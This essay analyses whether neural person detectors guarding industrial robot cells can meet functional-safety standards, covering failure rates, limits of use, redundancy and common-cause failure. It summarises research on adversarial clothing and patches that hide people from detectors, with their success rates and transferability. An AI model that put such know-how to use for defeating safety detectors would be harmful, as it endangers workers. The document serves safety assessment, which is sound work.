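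The researchers nevertheless distrust test-set scores, and an experiment illustrates why. They trained a small network on street scenes and looked for groups of artificial neurons in it that respond to the lower half of the body. The ten groups they list were active for 80 to 85% of the pedestrians in 383 test images. When the researchers masked the lower half of each person, the figures fell to between 5 and 25%. The network had evidently learned to use legs, which a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed. In a factory where workers often stand behind waist-high trolleys, a developer would want to know this before the first miss. The finding is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the network fails when legs are hidden. In the researchers' example picture, it still found a woman whose lower half they had masked.

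A strict demand to correct every known error would rule out all neural detectors, because every trained network has some. If Ford and colleagues are right, retraining on one attacked image would leave countless others. An assessor can consistently refuse to certify neural detectors for this reason. An assessor who is willing to certify them can still require an explanation for each kind of error. The error with the crouching worker occurred because the training images included too few crouching people, which the developers can remedy. For most adversarial examples, the best available explanation is that the pixels changed in a direction to which the network is very sensitive, and the developers cannot use that to predict what else will go wrong.

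### What a laser scanner cannot detect

Defenders of failure-rate targets can reasonably reply that every sensor that detects people has inputs that defeat it, and that safety standards do not require a sensor without them. Under those standards, the manufacturer can declare limits of use, and the plant has to stay within them. On this view, a printed patch is one more thing that the manual should exclude.

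A laser scanner shows what such a declaration can achieve. The scanner sends out pulses of light in a flat fan, just above the floor, and measures how long each takes to return. It misses a leg if too little light comes back or if no pulse hits it. For matt cloth that fills the beam, the returning light is proportional to

$$\frac{R}{r^2}$$

where *R* is the share of light that the cloth reflects and *r* is its distance. Take an invented scanner that can just detect cloth reflecting 2% at four metres. At two metres, cloth reflecting 0.5% is enough. If the scanner sends a pulse every half a degree, neighbouring pulses are 3.5 centimetres apart at four metres, so a leg five centimetres thick can't fit between them. An engineer can work out the blind spots from this description without searching for them. The scanner can't detect anything behind a pallet, anything above or below the fan, or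 cloth that is too dark. Polished metal may reflect the pulse away from the scanner, so somebody in mirror-finish leggings might walk in undetected. That is a crafted failure too, but the manufacturer can predict it and warn against it in the manual.

The scanner's blind spots are also predictable. Within its working range, more returning light does not make detection harder, so a test showing that it detects the darkest permitted cloth at the greatest permitted distance also covers lighter cloth and shorter distances. A few well-chosen trials replace an enormous number of random ones because testers can use the physics to infer the results of cases they haven't tried.

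For a network, the manufacturer could declare similar limits, such as a minimum height in pixels, a maximum degree of occlusion and a minimum light level, but these quantities do not determine whether the network detects a person. In an adversarial example, the person is as tall, as visible and as well lit as before, yet the network no longer detects them. A manual that lists only such limits therefore cannot state exactly which people the network will miss. The tester also cannot assume that a person who is closer, larger or better lit is easier to detect, so the network's success in the hardest permitted case does not show that it will succeed in the others.

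Being unable to describe when a detector fails is a real weakness, and a failure rate does not record it. Two detectors may each miss one entrant in four million. If the first does so only in situations that its manual describes, the plant can tell workers what to avoid, and an engineer can judge whether a new hall will bring more of those situations. If nobody can describe the situations in which the second fails, the plant has only the rate to rely on and must retest the detector after every relevant change.

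The contrast is not absolute, because the scanner's manufacturer also has only a rate for misses in dust or stray light, and a network's manufacturer can still declare that "within these limits, at most one entrant in four million goes undetected". This declaration is weaker than the scanner's because each set of conditions needs its own representative sample, and rare events are hard to test for. Mathematical proofs can establish limits for a network without sampling, but these are limits on pixel changes to a given image, and no plant manager can check whether a visitor will stay within them.

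Some detectors' limits may be easier to describe in words than others'. Given nearly unlimited data, the network with the curves made its ordinary errors around a boundary that anyone can describe. A person detector like that would miss people mainly when they were almost entirely hidden, and the manufacturer could set the declared limit some way short of that point. A developer can check for this by sorting the misses in a representative test by how much of the person was visible. If misses become steadily rarer as more of the person comes into view, a declared limit is meaningful. If people in plain view account for a good part of the misses, as the shoe-tying worker suggests for today's detectors, the manufacturer can't describe in the manual which situations are dangerous.

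## Can an attack, or a chance pattern that acts like one, be given a rate?

The visitor whose shirt had a printed patch that hid them from the detector in September may have printed it to get past the camera, or may have just liked the shirt. The robot was equally dangerous to them either way, but the difference matters to the designer because misses of this kind have a rate only if such patterns appear with a stable frequency.

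### An attacker does not follow an operational profile

An attacker chooses both the detector's input and the moment, so nobody can estimate the attacker's behaviour from past records. A plant may go ten years without an attack and then have three in the week after a round of dismissals.

An attacker can also change how often the safety function has to act. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical review of the two safety standards' security clauses, describes a chemical reactor that its designers expect to overheat at most once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat daily, the existing safety analysis may no longer be valid.

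If an attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it defines a distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect examples and train on them (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). When an attacker designs the pattern against the defender's own network, there is no fixed distribution to sample, because a new network leads to a new pattern.

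*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a measured failure rate can become obsolete as soon as someone designs a new attack. The researchers printed patterns on shirts and trousers, filmed two people turning on the spot in them, and tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the images. Clothes designed against the standard version hid the wearer in 96% of the images. An adversarially trained version missed people wearing the same clothes in only 5%, and a manufacturer might have reported that as the detector's failure rate for printed clothing. But when the researchers designed new clothes against the adversarially trained version, it missed the wearer in 77% of the images.

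An assessor can still estimate how likely an attack is. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, requires a security risk assessment that describes the likelihood of security events. The estimate depends on who has access to the plant, what they might want and what they know. It may help the owner decide whether to lock the hall, but it does not belong in a PFH alongside a contactor's failure rate, because nobody could check it by testing and it might change as soon as the plant announced a countermeasure.

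### What the safety standards leave to security analysis

Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1 requires the designer to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the designer finds such action reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends analysing the security threats, then analysing vulnerabilities to derive security requirements. It refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security, for guidance on both analyses. Requirements for security policies and services are outside the scope of IEC 61508-1. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticises these clauses for calling for analyses but no specific protective action.

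For machinery, IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to safety-related control systems. It covers vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit to make a machine unsafe. A detector that fails to detect a person because of the pattern on their shirt arguably has such a vulnerability.

But the usual security measures do little about it. A worked example in IEC 61511-2 includes written approval for access, virus checks and a ban on internet connections. The September visitor did not need a password, because the pattern reached the network through the lens, like every other image. To prevent this, the plant would have to control who enters the hall and what they wear.

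Even if safety and security are divided between two groups of engineers, both groups still work with the same detector. In *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, Doran argues that safety and security both depend on "high integrity", and he treats small changes to the input as both a security vulnerability and a safety problem. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for data exchange between machines, limited one version of a safety specification to functional safety, but stated that users must adequately reduce the risk of attacks for it to be meaningfully applicable. By the same logic, the robot cell's PFH holds only while nobody is attacking the cell.

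The two groups can undo each other's work. If the security engineers retrain the network to resist patches, it may miss more people in ordinary clothes, and the safety engineers' 12 million recorded entries no longer count as evidence of earlier use. Someone has to consider both problems when deciding on the detector. ISO/IEC plan for TS 22440, their coming specification for AI in safety functions, to include general considerations on how security threats affect safety.

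### Who would bother with an adversarial example?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many attackers would limit themselves to imperceptible changes. They found well over fifty papers on defences with much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the change imperceptible, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind, and spammers compose their images from scratch.

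A common example in this literature is a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Doing so requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The wind also knocks signs over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the robot cell. A saboteur with access to the camera cable could feed the network a recording of an empty floor and would not need an adversarial example. Someone who wants to walk in undetected could crouch behind the trolley. Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest such attack the *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the input wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered images and so make this attack more likely to succeed.

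The person most likely to defeat the detector may be an employee who is tired of the robot stopping unnecessarily. They would use whatever works, such as tape on the lens or a shirt that a colleague recommends. Safety engineers call this foreseeable misuse, and a designer can weaken the motive by reducing false alarms.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of it. He argues that the share of inputs on which a model fails often matters less to security than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. But he also thinks it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present, and proposes choosing a model based on how often one is present. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, a network trained to resist attacks was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. In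 a robot cell with 96 entries a day, that would be about seven attacks daily.

The paper's criticism concerns small changes to pixels, so it does not rule out attacks that use conspicuous patches or printed clothes. It is also about what attackers want, but a pattern can hide a person from a detector unintentionally.

### Patterns that turn up by chance

A print, a logo or a reflection has a frequency that the plant can measure, at least in principle. Let *D* be the number of demands per hour, *s* the share of entries in which the pattern appears, and *h* the probability that it hides the person until the deadline. The pattern then contributes

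$$\text{misses per hour} = D \times s \times h$$

Suppose that people wear a certain shirt in 1% of entries and that it hides its wearer half the time. With four entries an hour, the detector misses 4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.02 people per hour, or one every 50 hours. This is 20,000 times the limit for PL d. To stay within the limit, the shirt could appear in at most

$$s = \frac{10^{-6}}{4 \times 0.5} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

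or one entry in two million. For a single cell that means once in 57 years, and it would leave no allowance for any other failure. If several patterns have this effect, their contributions add up.

A two-week test would reliably expose the shirt only if about one entrant in 200 wore it, but any share above one in two million is enough to exceed the PL d limit.

Shadows can also form such patterns. For example, low sun could cast the shadow of a window grille across the floor for 20 minutes a day during one month of the year, and the detector could miss half of the people who walk through the stripes. If entries are spread evenly over the year, the stripes affect about 0.11% of them and cause 0.0023 misses per hour, about 2,300 times the limit. A test in any of the other eleven months would not detect this problem.

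Whether a pattern can be given a rate depends more on why it is in the cell than on who designed it. Suppose an employee buys a shirt meant to hide people from surveillance cameras, intending to wear it in town, and then wears it to work. If the shirt also works on the cell's detector, which depends on how well such patterns transfer between networks, the employee's entries into the cell in that shirt are chance events with a frequency, even though somebody designed the shirt to fool a network. But that frequency depends on fashion, and it could rise a hundredfold in one summer without any change to the cell.

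### Measurements with real clothing

A designer needs *h* to use the formula. Researchers have measured something close to it, the share of images in which a detector misses a person wearing a given pattern.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the physical test with the best controls. The researchers attached patches that look dark to a thermal camera to the inside of a coat, and optimised their layout against YOLOv9, a recent detector. Volunteers wore this coat and two comparison outfits: ordinary clothes, and a coat with the same kind of patches in random places. They turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres, indoors and outdoors, and the researchers took 6,000 images from the videos.

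Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, compared optimised camouflage with random camouflage in computer-generated scenes. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports a digital test of the same kind, with randomly coloured clothes as a further control. The table gives the share of images in which the detector missed the wearer.

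| Study | Detector and setting | Ordinary clothes or random colours | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv9, thermal, real people indoors, 3–7 m, all sides | 7.1% | 26.5% | 80.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same, outdoors | 8.4% | 23.0% | 76.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, real people, 4 m, all sides | no physical control | digital control only | 96.1% |
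| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5, digital | no such control | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures* | Faster R-CNN, digital | 0.17% | 1.1% | 99.5% |

The optimised patterns are far more effective than random ones in every comparison, so a print that works equally well by chance is probably rare. Random patterns still more than tripled the misses in the thermal test, and in the 2023 test random camouflage caused about six times as many misses as random colours. But when Wang and colleagues had people wear real clothes, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, while the optimised pattern hid its wearer in over 90% of images from most angles.

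A moderate effect per image can be a large one per entry. If the misses in the indoor thermal test were independent between frames, the probability of the detector missing someone five times in a row would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ in ordinary clothes and 1.3 × 10⁻³ in the randomly patched coat, so the pattern would raise the risk about 700-fold. Even the figure for ordinary clothes is seven times the limit for PL d. If the misses instead persisted through the whole entry, the probabilities would be 7% and 27%. People in the test were turning, and the results varied with the angle, so the true figures for someone who walks straight in probably lie between these extremes.

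The numbers from these experiments are hard to apply to the robot cell. Zhu and colleagues counted a detection only if the network's confidence was at least 0.7. They found that a lower threshold reduces misses, and a safety detector would probably use one. The people in the physical tests turned in front of the camera, whereas the camera in the cell looks down from above. In Wang and colleagues' digital scenes, raising the viewpoint from 5 to 30 degrees reduced the optimised pattern's effect from 98.8% to 88.9%, but a ceiling camera may look down much more steeply.

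An attack's success rate also depends on distance. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, clothes designed to defeat several defences at once hid the wearer in at least 65% of images at four metres, whichever of nine defences the detector used. The rates for most defences fell with distance, though all stayed above 20%. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) covers distances from 2.5 to 20 metres and all viewing angles, but mentions earlier methods that worked only between 3 and 6 metres and within 30 degrees of the front. Some recent tests cover an even smaller range. For *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore a printed patch no more than 1.5 metres from the camera and at most 30 degrees to the side, with 20 trials for each position. The comparison was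 with people who wore no patch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the optimised design from that of any bright square on the chest.

### How common are such patterns?

The clearest evidence that everyday clothing can act like an attack comes from tests of automatic emergency braking in cars. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the tests, which were run by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy that crossed the track in various clothes, under three levels of light. Two of the three cars struck the dummy in most runs. Some systems performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips than when it was all in black, as carsales'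 *Big problem with hi-vis revealed* reports.

The effect differs between systems. In night tests by the motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility clothing sometimes helped cars avoid the pedestrian and sometimes led to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. These tests cover the whole braking system, so they do not show whether a neural network caused the failures. High-visibility clothing can also cause problems for laser sensors. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle whose scanner often returned no distance for the reflective strips on a vest, so its developers used the points around the strips instead.

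In many factories everyone wears such a vest, which puts *s* close to 1. This makes the failure more dangerous but also easier to find, since a pattern so common would show up on the first day. Rare patterns are the problem, because no figure for *s* seems to exist for them. The car tests show that an ordinary garment can have a large effect, and the clothing experiments show that random patterns can have a moderate one. But the designer needs to know what share of people entering a workplace wear clothes that would hide them from a particular detector, and neither set of tests measured that.

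An average over a few random patterns would not give the rate either, because it could easily miss a rare shirt that always hides its wearer. Zhu and colleagues seem to have tested a single random layout, so their 26.5% describes one coat. To estimate the share of dangerous garments, someone would have to randomly sample the clothes people wear to work and film each one in front of the detector. Finding no dangerous garments in a sample of a thousand would show only that the share is probably below 0.3%.

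The plant can narrow the question by controlling *s*. Suppose it issues overalls in three designs and gives every visitor a plain coat to wear over their own clothes. The testers then have four garments to examine instead of everything shops sell, and they can film each from many angles, clean and dirty, wet and dry. They still have to allow for what people carry, shadows on the cloth, and visitors who leave the coat open.

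## Does transferable vulnerability make redundant neural detectors fail together?

A plant that can't keep every shirt that fools its person detector out of the robot cell could run a second neural network on the same camera images and stop the robot when either network reports a person. The robot then endangers someone only if both networks miss them. If each network misses one entrant in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million entries, which is good enough for PL e. But researchers have found that an adversarial example built against one model often fools another, which they call *transferability*. Networks that share this weakness may also share ordinary ones. If they do, a crouching worker missed by one network is likely to be missed by the other.

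### Two contactors and a common cause

The robot cell's two contactors already provide some redundancy. Designers practically have to use redundancy or automatic testing at the higher performance levels, because ISO 13849-1 normally limits the mean time to dangerous failure they may claim for one channel to 100 years. ISO's draft technical report ISO/TR 13849-3 (2025) converts this limit into a failure rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so a single untested channel can reach PL c at best.

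Two contactors can still fail together. If the control cabinet overheats, both may weld shut in the same afternoon. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and they usually describe it with a *beta factor*, β, the fraction of one channel's failures that also strike the other. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ and the controller checks both every *T* hours, then

$$\text{PFH} \approx \beta\lambda + \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\,T$$

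The second term covers two unrelated failures between checks. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a daily check and a β of 2%, it is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The common-cause term is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 870 times larger. The second contactor therefore reduces the failure rate about fiftyfold, and checking more often would barely reduce it further.

The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 fixes β at 2%. To use it, the designer must score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures such as separating the channels' cables, using different technologies, and protecting against overvoltage. IEC 61508-6 has a longer questionnaire that gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. Both methods were built for hardware. The title of the IEC 61508-6 annex includes the words "hardware-related common cause failures", and according to the ISO draft, the PFH calculation covers only random hardware failures. Neither scoring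 list has an entry for two networks trained on the same images.

The same model can describe two detectors, with the probability *p* of a miss on demand in place of the failure rate:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The table applies it to two networks that each miss one entrant in 10,000, with four entries an hour.

| Share of one network's misses that the other repeats (β) | Both miss the same person | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit for PL d |
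|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 times lower |
| 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 times higher |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 times higher |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 240 times higher |

To meet PL d, β would have to be below about 0.24%. A designer who reused the contactors' value of 2% would miss the target, and nothing suggests that two networks are as independent as two contactors.

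### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, show how much redundancy could improve detection with mediocre detectors if they were independent. They consider driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres an hour and must detect obstacles on the track. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so it fails to brake only if all six channels miss the obstacle.

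Judging by published results, Gleirscher and colleagues don't expect either type of channel to miss fewer than 2% of obstacles today. For their example they assume 4%. A pair of independent channels then misses 0.04², or 0.0016. With two obstacles a day, or 2/24 per hour, the rate for three independent pairs is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

The limit they adopt is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, so the design passes with a margin of almost 300. (For a single module they give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their formula yields 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The lower figure would fit one obstacle a day instead of two. The slip does not affect the result for three modules.)

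The margin disappears if the modules share even a few of their misses. Suppose that 1% of the obstacles that one pair misses also escape the other two, perhaps because they are grey and lie on grey ballast. The rate is then

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \times 0.01 = 1.3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

or 13 times the limit. To stay within it, the shared fraction has to be below about 0.075%. This still grants that the two channels inside each pair are independent. Without that assumption, at most one in about 33,000 of a single channel's misses may strike all six.

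Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that their calculation requires the channels to miss obstacles independently, and they propose a test for this. For each test image, an existing algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to a channel's answer. The tester records these pixels for both channels over a long series of images and applies a chi-square test, a standard check for statistical dependence. If the test shows dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently, and they multiply the channels' probabilities of a miss. They report no data from such a test.

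The conclusion does not follow, because one channel may recognise a person by the legs and the other by the head, and both may still fail in heavy rain. Conversely, two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their essential pixels should coincide even if their rare misses do not. A chi-square test that finds no dependence also does not prove independence, particularly at the level of 0.075%. Bad weather is the only common cause the design addresses. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect fog or snow in its images and raise an alarm, which stops the train.

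They caution that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults, not against failures caused by imperfect machine learning, so nobody could certify the detector under the current European railway standards alone. They propose ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows the failure model to include such errors. They also advise developers to verify that the network has no adversarial examples before starting the long statistical tests. If Ford and colleagues are right about errors in noise, hardly any network would pass that check.

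### The price of showing independence

Redundancy appeals to testers as well as designers because it reduces the testing required. For PL d, a single detector may miss at most one entrant in four million, and a tester needs 12 million entries without a miss to show that it meets this limit. Two independent detectors may each miss one in 2,000, which a tester can show with only about 6,000 entries.

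Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out the saving for automated cars in Germany. To show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver, they would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two independent subsystems the figure falls to 52 million, and with three to 1.5 million. They then drop the assumption of independence and describe the dependence by the correlation ρ between the errors of two subsystems, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide:

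$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

For rare errors, ρ has the same role as β. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the number of frames required from 52 million to 37 billion.

The tester also has to show that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the robot cell, if each detector misses one entrant in 2,000, β must not exceed about 1 in 2,000 either. To show this, the tester needs some 6,000 people whom the first detector missed, and the second must have detected all of them. At one miss per 2,000 entries, collecting them takes 12 million entries. Better detectors don't help, because their misses are rarer and take longer to collect. For the train, the tester would need about 4,000 misses by one pair, which would take a single train some 3,400 years at two obstacles a day.

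The saving is real only if there is some other reason to believe that the channels fail independently. Hardware engineers have such a reason because they know fairly well what makes contactors fail and can separate the channels accordingly.

### Programs written by different people

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, a method called *N-version programming*, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 programs, written by students at two universities from one specification, on a million test cases each. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a small number of fault categories. The students had worked independently but found the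 same parts of the problem difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee had given the mathematical reason a year earlier. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on the input *x*. It measures how difficult *x* is. Two teams that work separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and the average over all inputs is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

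The first term is what independence would give. The variance of the difficulty is added to it, and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. The same effect makes persistent misses dominate over several frames, but here it acts across programs instead of frames. Suppose that detectors miss 1% of entrants on average, but one entrant in a hundred is so awkwardly placed that half of all detectors miss them. Two separately developed detectors then both miss 0.25% of entrants, 25 times the 0.01% that independence predicts.

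θ remains theoretical for hand-written programs because nobody pays for a hundred versions of one. For neural networks, a developer can estimate it by training twenty from different random starting points and counting how many miss each recorded entry. A second network of the same kind would rarely help with entries that nearly all twenty miss.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for the other, and the last term becomes a covariance. This covariance can be negative, so two channels can in principle fail together less often than independent ones. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of the field, reports that Littlewood and colleagues think different development decisions will very likely produce programs that behave differently.

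Programmers have recently repeated the experiment with programs written by language models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron and colleagues had three programs written by AI agents vote on each answer, and the average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The improvement depended mainly on which models they combined. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also warns that using different suppliers is weak evidence of independence, because their models may be trained on overlapping data or start from the same base model. The same could be true of two person detectors from different catalogues.

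### Errors that neural networks share

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), and varied whether the two networks had the same training pictures, architecture and method of setting the initial parameters. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages.

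| Pair of networks | Errors of one network | Correlation | Errors common to both | If the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything the same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, everything different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, everything the same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs, everything different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% | 11% |

Almost all of the reduction in correlation came from training the networks on different pictures. Changing the architecture or initialisation made almost no difference, although the changed architecture had just one extra layer. The pairs trained on separate pictures were also less accurate. As a result, both networks were wrong together just as often as in pairs without this diversity on letters, and more often on photographs. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation would not have made the person in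 the cell safer, because that person is in danger whenever both networks miss them.

The correlation was close to 1 among the half of the letters that the networks classified most confidently, and about 0.25 among the least confident eighth. Some of the confident errors may be letters that look like another letter or are mislabelled. High correlation is worse for a safety function when confidence is high than when it is low, because a low-confidence detection can at least trigger a precautionary stop.

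Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to fail independently by penalising shared errors. This brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, though not nearly well enough to achieve the savings in testing. All these networks err on between 9% and 34% of pictures, so we can't infer from them the correlation for detectors that miss one person in 10,000. It might be lower, or it might be higher if the misses that remain after long development mostly involve people no network can detect.

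Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each image, they listed every object that was present or that any detector reported, and calculated the share that all the detectors got wrong. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD have different designs.

| Detectors | Objects on which all were wrong |
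|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% |
| Five detectors of different design | 4.4% |
| YOLOv8n on five cameras side by side | 9.7% |

A second YOLO removes only a quarter of the errors, while a detector of a different design removes half, as much as four additional cameras with the same network. If RT-DETR erred as often as YOLOv8n and independently of it, the two would share only 3.8%. Architecture evidently matters more here than in the classifier experiments, probably because these detectors differ in far more than one layer.

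These shares are not beta factors, because they include false alarms as well as misses, and their denominator, a count of objects, grows with every detector that adds false alarms of its own. Those extra alarms would also stop a robot cell, since it stops whenever any detector reports a person.

Networks that receive the same image also share any fault in it. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes tests of several detectors on images with simulated camera faults. Most of them tolerated scratches and dirt on the lens well, but simulating the loss of the colour filter in front of the sensor reduced average precision to below 10%. None of the detectors had seen altered colours in training, so they shared this cause of failure. Two of the detectors needed a pair of cameras to judge depth, and the failure of either camera severely affected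 them, so the second camera did not add redundancy.

### Patches that fool several detectors

In transfer experiments, researchers optimise a patch against one detector and then show it to others. The results vary widely.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that patches greatly reduced person detection even by models that were not used to design them. Bayer and Münch (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, compared many detectors on a standard dataset of images of people and found that patches made with larger models transfer better than those made with smaller ones. According to *DePatch* (2024), an older clothing pattern loses nearly all its effect on detectors other than its target. The paper's own patch transfers very well among YOLO detectors and among the R-CNN family, which includes Faster R-CNN, but less well between the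 two families. The researchers suspect that R-CNN detectors are harder to fool because they examine many more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to find the person. The more recent *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* claims strong transfer between the two families in both directions.

Only some of the figures can be compared with misses. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches made against Faster R-CNN changed the confidence of various detectors by an average of 39% in digital tests and 52% in physical ones. After the larger change, a detector that had been 90% confident would still be about 40% confident, so it would miss the object at a threshold of 0.7 but find it at 0.3. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches that had not been optimised against any detector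 lowered the average precision of five detectors by only three to four percentage points. Patches and image noise together lowered it by 16 to 21 points, but noise was not tested alone, so it is unclear how much the patches contributed. Gao's *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* found that altered images of traffic signs caused more failures in three other networks than random changes did, but far fewer than in the network he had attacked.

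An attacker who knows that the cell has two networks can optimise a patch against both instead of relying on transfer. In the 2019 experiments, the most effective patches were those optimised against several detectors at once. A second network on the same camera makes such an attack harder, but how much harder cannot be calculated from a beta factor.

### From transfer to joint misses

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by the features that networks learn. Two networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar patterns, so a change to those patterns fools both. A patch that transfers is therefore good evidence that two detectors recognise people in partly the same way. (Redundancy does help against flaws of the type that Nakkiran constructed, which fool only one network.)

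The transfer rate is a poor estimate of β because it depends on who made the patch and on the direction of transfer. The older clothing pattern would make a YOLO and an R-CNN detector look nearly independent, and the newest patches would make them look closely related, although the detectors and the people they miss at work are the same in both cases. A patch made on a large network may also fool a small one much more often than the reverse, but the number of people both miss in a year is the same whichever network is considered first.

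Transfer does put a floor under β if patterns that act like patches occur in the plant. Let *w* be the share of the first network's misses that such patterns cause, and *t* the fraction of these in which the pattern also defeats the second network. Then

$$\beta \geq w \times t$$

If patterns cause 1% of the misses and half of them transfer, β is at least 0.5%, twice what PL d allows in the example with two networks. Even perfect transfer contributes nothing to β if no such pattern ever enters the cell, because *w* is then zero. The experiments measure *t* only for optimised patterns, and nobody seems to have measured *w*.

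Even a low transfer rate does not show that the detectors fail independently, because they can share misses that have nothing to do with patches. If both sets of training pictures contain few crouching people, both detectors will tend to miss a worker who crouches to tie a shoelace. If a box hides almost all of a person from the camera, a second network cannot recover the missing information from the same image.

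Patches transfer best between detectors of the same family, and in Nagao and Machida's simulator such detectors also have the most errors in common. None of these experiments measured both quantities for the same pairs, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it would justify using transfer as a quick screening test. If a patch made for one candidate defeats the other straight away, the designer can look for a different second detector before recording any entries.

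A laser scanner near the floor is probably a more promising partner for a neural detector than a second network on the same camera. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the designer wants a method that works well on inputs that are difficult for the network. Printed patterns do not affect the scanner, posture has little effect on it, and its blind spots have little to do with what a network learned. The two can still fail together, because a pallet or dust can hide a person from both.

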